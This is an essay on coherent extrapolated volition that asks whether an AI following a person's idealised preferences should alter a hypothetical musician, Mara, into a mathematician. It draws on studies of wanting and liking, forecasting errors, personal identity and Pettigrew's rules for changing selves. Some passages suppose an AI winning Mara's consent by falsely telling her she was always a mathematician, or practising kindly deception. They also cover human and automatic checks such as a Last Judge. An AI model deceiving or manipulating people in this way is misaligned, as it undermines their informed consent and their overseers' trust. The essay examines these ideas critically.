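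Berridge and Robinson judged how much rats liked a taste from their facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. The researchers destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding, but when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. In a 2003 experiment by Susana Peciña, Berridge and others, mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

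A later experiment separated wanting from any memory of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt water disgusting.

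This evidence is mostly about animals and simple rewards, and the "wanting" in it is an urge that a cue can trigger. Berridge and Robinson put the word in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire. Such urges affect people too. Some patients who take dopamine-stimulating drugs for Parkinson's disease, for example, start to gamble or shop compulsively. Mara's idealised self is assumed to be free of such urges when it recommends mathematics, but the experiments are still relevant to an AI that infers people's wishes from what they pursue most eagerly. It could mistake a compulsion for a wish, and would then recommend lives that people neither enjoyed nor endorsed.

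In *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed *approving* as a third attitude, alongside wanting and liking. To approve of an activity is to see it as fitting the person one wants to be. Approval is close to endorsement, and a person can approve of an activity without wanting or liking it.

| Activity | Wants it | Likes it | Approves of it |
|---|---|---|---|
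| Mara playing music | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit's addict taking the drug | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who dreads going to the gym but enjoys it once there | No | Yes | Yes |
| The parent working for thirty years in a job she hates | No | No | Yes |

Alexander thinks approval has a weak influence on behaviour. It may lead someone to buy a gym membership, which takes five minutes, but not to go every morning. If he is right, people with more self-control would give up more for their ideals than we would expect from how they behave now. The parent keeps up the sacrifice for thirty years, but many people who would approve of such a sacrifice may never make it.

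CEV's clause about being more the people we wished we were would give approval more influence over our choices than it has in ordinary life. An idealised self might therefore choose unenjoyable lives more often than the surveys suggest. This is speculation, since Alexander based the idea on observation and introspection, not on experiments like Berridge and Robinson's. But it is a reason not to assume that idealisation would always make us more likely to choose what we would enjoy.

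### Errors in predicting enjoyment

The best reason to expect idealisation to bring people's preferences closer to what they would enjoy is that people are bad at predicting their own enjoyment. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected to be much happier if they got tenure than if they didn't. But among people who had already been through the decision, those who got tenure were not significantly happier than those who didn't.

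*Ecological Engineering* attributes such errors to our ignorance of *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency to get used to good and bad changes. Its example is income, which people pursue as though it would make them much happier than it does. It also claims that income has little effect on happiness once people can meet their basic needs, but Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) later found that, for most people, happiness keeps rising with income, although each further gain takes a larger rise in income.

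Some of the apparent error may also come from how researchers ask their questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) pointed out that people often seem to predict how they will feel *about* an event, whereas researchers later ask them how they feel in general. When Levine's team asked about the event both times, the predictions were much more accurate. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this flaw had also found exaggerated predictions. People do seem to mispredict their feelings, but it is uncertain by how much.

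Better information can help people predict what they will enjoy. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short speed date. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man made more accurate predictions than women who had seen his photograph and profile. Most of the women had expected the profile to be more useful. People choosing a life might therefore learn more from someone already living it than from a detailed description. They might not think to ask, but an extrapolation of their preferences could supply that knowledge.

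People also underestimate how much their tastes will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than slightly younger people expected over the next one. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago. If Mara were real, we should not put too much trust in her conviction that she will always love music and never enjoy proofs.

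However, better forecasts would correct only some of the choices in Benjamin and colleagues' surveys. A woman might take the $140,000 job because she wrongly expects to enjoy being rich. If she knew how tired she would be, she might choose more sleep instead, which she would enjoy more. But 12% of the Denver patients chose the money even though they expected to be happier with more sleep, so confirming that expectation would give them no new reason to change their minds.

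If Mara is overestimating how bored she would be by mathematics, an accurate forecast would make it a less painful choice. She would then be a weaker example of someone whose idealised self recommends a life she would not enjoy.

### Which changes people refuse, and which they think they would survive

Whether Mara should let an AI give her a love of proofs depends partly on whether she would still be herself afterwards. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin report four studies in which they asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities and traits. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt in company, than less fundamental ones, such as memory.

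This reluctance depended on the advertising. When a slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, rather than making them more than they were, interest in the drugs for fundamental traits rose and the preference for the other drugs disappeared. An AI might therefore get Mara's consent to a large change by telling her that she had always really been a mathematician. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the change preserved anything important to her.

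People may also refuse a drug without thinking it would end their existence. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked about identity more directly in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). In five experiments, participants judged how much various changes would affect who someone was. The scenarios included brain injuries, pills that altered a single mental trait, and meeting an old friend after forty years. Participants thought changes to moral character affected identity most. Memories mattered too, especially those tied to emotion and to the person's own past, but changes to perception and basic thinking mattered little.

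Families who had seen real changes in a relative gave answers similar to those people gave about imaginary cases. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often changes people's moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects their memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects their movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person. Changes in moral traits predicted this feeling much better than memory loss did.

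Replacing Mara's love of music with a love of proofs is not a moral change, so if she remained as kind and honest as before, most people would probably say she had survived it, although Mara herself might regard music as essential to her. They would presumably be more troubled by a change that made her cruel but left her love of music intact. Parfit's Russian fits this pattern, because he feared losing his ideals, not his memories or habits.

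People's judgements about identity also depend on the direction of a moral change. Kevin Tobia (2015) used the story of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who reportedly became rude and unreliable after an iron rod passed through his brain. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Participants were more inclined to think that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person, even though the two changes were equally large. Measures of psychological connectedness would not predict this difference, because they treat changes of the same size alike, whatever their direction.

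Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, doubt that most of these studies are about numerical identity. When a wife says that her husband is not the man she married, she means that he is no longer *like* the man she married, not that a stranger has replaced him. She still visits him in hospital and does not think of herself as a widow. If participants were using "the same person" in this looser way, their answers are better evidence of which changes upset people than of which changes people think would end someone's existence.

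Even a survey free of this ambiguity could not establish whether Mara would survive, because most people could be wrong about identity, just as most people once wrongly believed that the sun went round the earth. Their beliefs would settle the question only if we could simply decide that it was still us, as Yudkowsky's commenter thought. But the surveys matter for CEV. If most people care more about keeping their principles than their memories, and still would after reflection, an extrapolation should give that wish more weight, whichever theory of identity is correct.

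The asymmetry between improvement and corruption may come from a belief about what people are really like. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to say it did when they thought the change was for the better. In a second study, liberals and conservatives disagreed about whose true self had emerged, because each group tended to see its own values in the true self. A third study found the same tendency whether the behaviour came from someone's feelings or from beliefs that conflicted with them, so participants were not just equating the true self with feelings or with beliefs.

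Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found a similar belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore, Colombia and the United States, even among people with a low opinion of humanity. This belief may explain part of the appeal of Yudkowsky's example of Fred, whose volition excludes the murder he is planning. The example does not rest on this belief alone, because Fred hopes to be rid of hatred. But readers who disapprove of murder may assume that the peaceful Fred is the real one before they learn what he hopes for.

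The designers of an extrapolation could make the same mistake. A programmer who thinks mathematics is nobler than music might regard the mathematician as the true Mara and think ignorance had held the musician back, while a programmer who loves music might see the same change as brainwashing.

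## How different rules change what an extrapolation recommends

After Mara's idealised self has ranked her possible futures, the AI's designers still have to decide how to use the ranking. They could follow it unchanged, add rules to protect Mara's enjoyment or her identity, or let Mara reject futures she dislikes. A few invented numbers illustrate how much this choice matters.

Suppose Mara has four possible futures, and her idealised self scores each one out of 100. The AI also predicts how much the person living each future would enjoy it, out of 10, and how connected that person would be to Mara as she is now. A connectedness of 1 means that all the links between them remain.

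| Future | Idealised ranking | Enjoyment | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: music, with Mara unaltered | 60 | 8 | 1.0 |
| B: contemplation, with Mara unaltered | 90 | 2 | 0.9 |
| C: contemplation, after a sudden alteration | 100 | 9 | 0.3 |
| D: contemplation, after growing into it for ten years | 85 | 7 | 0.6 |

Mara's idealised self thinks contemplation is much more worthwhile than music. She prefers C to B because it is the same life without the boredom, and B to D because growing into the life takes up ten years. (D's connectedness is what remains after ten years if 5% of the links disappear each year.)

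| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking alone | C | It has the highest score, 100 |
| Require connectedness of at least 0.5 | B | This excludes C, and B scores highest of the rest |
| Multiply ranking by connectedness | B | B gets 81, A 60, D 51 and C 30 |
| Require enjoyment of at least 5 | C | This excludes only B |
| Require both minimums | D | This excludes B and C, and D beats A by 85 to 60 |
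| Multiply, and require enjoyment of at least 5 | A | This excludes B, and A beats D by 60 to 51 |

Both rules based only on identity lead to B, so a designer who worried only about replacing Mara would leave her bored. The enjoyment rule alone leads to C, where a contented mathematician has lost 70% of her links to Mara.

### Which results depend on the numbers

An identity rule ignores enjoyment, but it chooses a dull life only if that life ranks highest among those that preserve Mara's identity. Here B beats D by only five points. If Mara could expect to live for a thousand years, ten years of preparation would hardly matter, and her idealised self might score D almost as highly as C. The identity minimum would then choose D, which Mara would enjoy.

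The two minimums together lead to D only because of where we set them. If we required a connectedness of 0.7, or an enjoyment of 8, Mara would stay with her music. The last rule's result also depends on the numbers in the table, since D would beat A if D's connectedness were 0.71 instead of 0.6.

The connectedness figures have a more basic problem. We measured D after ten years and the other futures at the start, but Mara would also change during ten years of playing music. If we measure all four after ten years and apply the same ordinary losses to A, B and C, their connectedness falls to 0.6, 0.54 and 0.18. Multiplication then gives 51 for D, about 49 for B, 36 for A and 18 for C, so D scores highest with or without the enjoyment minimum.

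The designers would do better to compare each future with how much Mara would have changed anyway, since ordinary change would eventually take even the music below a fixed minimum. This comparison seems fairer because it does not count ordinary change against only one future.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

We could compromise between them by multiplying each future's score by its connectedness, but the result would depend on where the scale starts. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) compares numbers for how much someone values things with temperatures, which we can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 300 to every score in our example would change neither the order of the futures nor the gaps between them, but after multiplying, music would now win with 360 against 351 for B.

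Multiplication is worse still when all the options are bad. Suppose one life scores −50 and leaves Mara unchanged, while another scores −100 and leaves her with a connectedness of 0.3. The products are −50 and −30, so the AI would choose the worse life because it changed her more.

Pettigrew uses a different calculation. One of his characters, Blandine, spent years preparing to be a musician because she valued the emotional side of life above everything else. Recently she stopped caring about that, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, describes himself as a collective of selves with different values, and he would treat Blandine in the same way. His rule has three steps:

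- Each of her past, present and future selves scores every possible outcome by what she values at that time.
- We average these scores, giving each self a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to 1. In symbols, the combined score is α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, where each u is one self's score and each α is her weight.
- We multiply the combined score for each outcome by how likely Blandine now thinks it is, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

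Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) explains that rationality requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to 1. But Pettigrew also thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. Connectedness therefore affects how much weight each self gets, whereas in our multiplied score it affects how much a life is worth.

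Suppose the present Mara rates life as a musician 70 and life as the altered mathematician 50. If she stays a musician, her later self will also rate that life 70. If the AI alters her, the mathematician will rate her own life 100. With equal weights, the alteration averages 75 and music averages 70, so the alteration wins. But if the mathematician's rating gets only 0.3 times the weight of the present Mara's, the alteration averages about 62 and music wins.

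This average avoids both faults of multiplication. Adding 300 to everybody's scores adds 300 to every average, and a life that all the selves score at −100 stays at −100. But all the selves must use the same scale. Otherwise, averaging Mara's scores with the mathematician's would be like averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones.

The result can also depend on how finely we describe the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. If the outcome is "becoming Sophie's parent", all his selves score it 2 and not adopting 1, so he should adopt. But his feelings about having an introverted or extroverted child would change as he got to know her. When he treats these as separate outcomes and combines the scores using his present expectations, adoption scores 0, so he should not adopt. He proposes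 describing the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves would care about. For Mara, "contemplation" would be too vague, so the AI would have to specify which problems she would work on and whether she would still see her friends.

A rule can also give weight to past selves. Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It is reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Similarly, the younger Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise and study, and her school work later helped her get the physics place. Pettigrew argues that we are sometimes obliged to give weight to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited us. If years of practising scales and arpeggios taught Mara the concentration she would need for proofs, her younger self might have a claim against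 her giving up music altogether.

None of this includes Mara's idealised self, who recommends mathematics. Pettigrew's rule combines the values a person has had, has now or might come to have, and Mara may never become that self. We could add her idealised self to the collective, but if we weighted that self by her connectedness to Mara, she might have very little influence.

Burri objects to favouring the selves closest to us. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to charity, though he knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Giving his present self extra weight supports the donation. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits and expects to become more generous later. The same weighting supports committing to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Weighting by connectedness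 would protect Mara's love of music, but it would equally protect a love of cruelty.

### Letting Mara refuse

The AI could instead explain the four futures to the actual Mara, let her veto any of them, and then follow her idealised self's ranking of the rest. If she refuses B because it would bore her and C because she thinks the mathematician would not be her, the AI recommends D. If she vetoes every route to becoming a mathematician, she keeps her music. If she is happy to be altered overnight, she gets C.

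The veto can therefore give the same result as the two minimums, but the designers do not have to decide how much boredom or change is too much. It also leaves Heathwood's Samaritan free to accept her life of toil.

A veto can still allow people to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared about it slightly less. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who strikes a better balance, would gradually change him. He could refuse a sudden change and still choose to see more of Gail.

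The AI must ask before it changes anything, since the change itself could make Mara grateful for it. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

The main drawback of a veto, as with the young Russian's document, is that later selves have no say. Pettigrew's average would let a later preference prevail if it were strong enough. Still, mistakenly refusing a change would often do less damage than mistakenly making one, because the AI could ask her again the following year.

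Yudkowsky does not want an AI to defer completely to the actual self. He imagines a genie that tells Fred his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. This is an argument against obeying every command, but a veto gives Mara less power than full obedience would, because it only lets her refuse what the AI proposes, not demand something else.

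Under CEV, a person's immediate decision carries some weight, but the predicted horror of her future self may outweigh it. Yudkowsky expects this to change as people become wiser. Once their decisions generally match their extrapolated wishes, they could vote directly on what happens. Mara's authority would grow as she came to understand her choices. This seems sensible for shared decisions, but it gives her little protection if the AI proposes at the start to alter her.

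### Distance, regret and the Last Judge

Under Yudkowsky's rule about distance, as in his cheesecake example, "do this" loses force faster than "don't do that" as the distance grows. Suppose a positive recommendation keeps 90% of its force if Mara would readily accept the reasons for it, but only half if she would need years of education first. At the shorter distance, C scores 90, B 81 and D about 77, all above the 60 for leaving Mara with her music. At the longer distance, they score 50, 45 and about 43, so leaving her with her music scores highest.

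The rule could therefore save Mara from a boring life, but only if the case for that life is hard to explain. If she understood the case, her boredom would make no difference to the calculation.

It also matters whether a recommendation counts as "do this" or "don't". An idealised self could phrase advice to take up mathematics as a warning against wasting a life on music. Yudkowsky partly deals with this by asking how narrow a range of futures the AI would have to aim for, so that it needs less agreement to avoid one particular future than to bring one about. A warning against music would leave Mara free to try gardening, chess or medicine, and would not justify steering her into mathematics.

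CEV also takes predictable regret into account. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." This could count against B, since Mara would complain every day, but it might not count against C, because the altered mathematician would have nothing to complain about. A regret test is therefore closer to an enjoyment rule than to an identity rule, and it could even favour alterations that remove the capacity for regret.

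A human check might catch this. Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In 2004 he was unsure whether the theory of safe AI would require one, and he worried that it would give people from the past a veto over the future. The Judge's choice could be agonising. In one of his examples, the Judge sees weeping parents whose infants the AI has allowed to develop into something other than human adults, and reads wise-sounding arguments for letting it happen.

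Arbital describes the same problem as a choice between safety and temptation, because checking the result can catch mistakes but also tempts people to reject or change it. Ancient Greeks who looked at the result of their own coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might have cancelled it because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused to look, a programming mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to have a single volunteer review the result in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the result in their own favour.

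A Judge who saw a world of bored mathematicians might well say no. If the mathematicians were all happy, he would also have to ask how they became happy and whether they were still the people who had lived before. Even then, he could only reject the whole outcome. He could not ask for the same change to happen more slowly, which is what replacing C with D would require. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should have about three attempts at the procedure, but not sixteen, because with that many they could keep trying until they got a future that suited them.

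Arbital also proposes a check with no human judge. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of the project's contributors, and use the contributors' extrapolated wishes to approve or reject the first result. If it rejected that result, it would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. If the new result failed the same check, the AI would shut down. This might stop a selfish majority, but it would be a poor check on a fault in idealisation itself, because if idealisation makes people undervalue enjoyment, the contributors' idealised selves would undervalue it too.

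### The starting procedure and the place to live

Two days after writing his essay, Yudkowsky thought it needed correcting because he had confused two things. The first was CEV as a starting procedure, which is meant to work out what arrangement people would want. The second was CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", one arrangement they might choose, in which their extrapolated wishes set the background rules of everyday life. He therefore reclassified the rules about distance and influence, which would suit such a society.

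His reason was that the starting procedure must be easy to replace. If every change requires broad agreement, people may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. Compromise is especially hard to escape, because people would have to compromise on how to end it. He allowed that the starting procedure might still include the influence rules if they did not obstruct improvements. So Mara cannot rely on the cheesecake rule to protect her from the first version of CEV.

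She might have to rely on what people choose next. The starting procedure can work out what code humanity would want to run, and the answer might include a right to refuse alteration or a rule against boring lives. But the starting procedure affects what comes later, and Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable ones might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standards. If the starting procedure ignored identity, its successor might ignore it too, and the result might then be acceptable by the successor's standards.

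### Writing in rules by hand

If the designers are worried about this, they could write both minimums into the code. Yudkowsky opposes writing in values by hand for several reasons, some of which apply more strongly than others.

A list of human drives might include only ten out of hundreds, and Yudkowsky adds that programmers would copy even those ten imperfectly. Arbital gives the example of the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which has about thirty entries, including pleasure, and is still incomplete.

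This is a strong argument against telling an AI only to maximise enjoyment, but it does not count against a minimum. With both minimums in place, the choice between A and D still depends on the idealised ranking, which can reflect everything else Mara cares about.

Another reason is that the programmers may be wrong. If the ancient Greeks had written their values into an AI, their descendants would have had to live with them. A minimum of 0.5 for connectedness or 5 for enjoyment seems likely to need revision, and we have already seen that a fixed limit on change fails over a long life. The objection applies to these minimums, though less to a rule that people can change later.

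The reason that seems hardest to answer concerns the programmers' authority. Yudkowsky imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear getting the future wrong. He would tell them not to build in their present convictions, so he thinks he should not build in his own. An enjoyment minimum might seem harmless to most programmers, but Maud, the ascetic who thinks pleasures come from the devil, would see it as somebody else's religion. An identity minimum could offend people who believe the self is an illusion to overcome.

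Nobody can design CEV without making some moral choices. Yudkowsky himself says that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision. Arbital's second extrapolation leaves out anyone's willingness to trample on others. That exclusion is a value judgment by the designers, even if a popular one. The designers have to ask which built-in choices impose least on people who disagree.

A right to refuse changes to one's own mind imposes less than either minimum, because Maud can refuse pleasure and someone else can accept transformation. Yudkowsky's wish to avoid irreversible steps also gives it some support. If an AI altered everyone before they had finished reconsidering its rules, only altered people would be left to reconsider them. Unlike a permanent definition, a temporary ban on altering people without their consent would leave the question of personal identity open.

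### Preferences about the kind of person one is

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed combining a person's many inconsistent preferences into one consistent set. He thought preferences about one's own identity might need separate treatment because they were more fragile than preferences about the world. Simply adding up all the preferences would let a large gain in one respect make up for the complete loss of another.

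*Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with two robots that sort red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Before they start, one robot doesn't mind which of them does the sorting. Partway through, it turns out to care about doing its share. It gives priority to its own contribution while it is behind the other robot, and is indifferent again once it has caught up. Armstrong represents this preference with a smoothed *minimum* of the two contributions, which depends mostly on the smaller one.

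Suppose Mara wants to be a musician and someone who understands deep things, and we score three of her futures on each wish.

| Future | Being a musician | Understanding deep things | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: music | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| C: sudden alteration | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| D: gradual growth, with some music | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Adding the scores favours the sudden alteration, but taking the minimum favours gradual growth, which preserves something of both. Taking the minimum may be closer to what people mean when they say they want to remain themselves. It also protects what Mara herself wants protected, so she could change a great deal in ways she doesn't care about.

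However, the method protects only the parts of Mara's identity that she wants to keep. If she did not want to remain a musician, or even to survive, the minimum would have nothing to protect. Timing also matters, since the robot gives different answers before and during the job. Armstrong would follow the later answer if the robot wanted strongly enough to be guided by its future preferences. If Mara wanted the same, the AI might use a future attachment to mathematics to justify giving up her present attachment to music.

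### Extrapolated values in recent work

Some researchers have since abandoned the idea of a single extrapolated goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises alignment research for assuming that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and calls CEV perhaps the most perfect expression of that assumption. If no such goal exists, the designers should not expect better modelling to reveal whether humanity wants music or mathematics.

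*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a predecessor to its own approach, which aims to help people flourish throughout the development and use of AI without assuming that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. An AI built on this approach could help Mara play better this year without first working out what she would want after ten thousand years of thought. It would still need a view about whether she flourishes more as a happy musician or as a bored mathematician.

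A third paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), keeps the idea that AI should follow an idealised version of what people want, but adds a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Extrapolated wishes cannot override this floor. For example, if idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a CEV system would deceive people, but the floor would prevent this. The paper defends these requirements on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed, and it leaves people's final values open.

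The floor would stop an AI from winning Mara's consent by falsely telling her that she had always been a mathematician at heart. But it has no rule about enjoyment or identity, and the same defence would not easily justify one, because Mara can pursue many goals without enjoying herself, and a successor who shared her goals could pursue them without being her.
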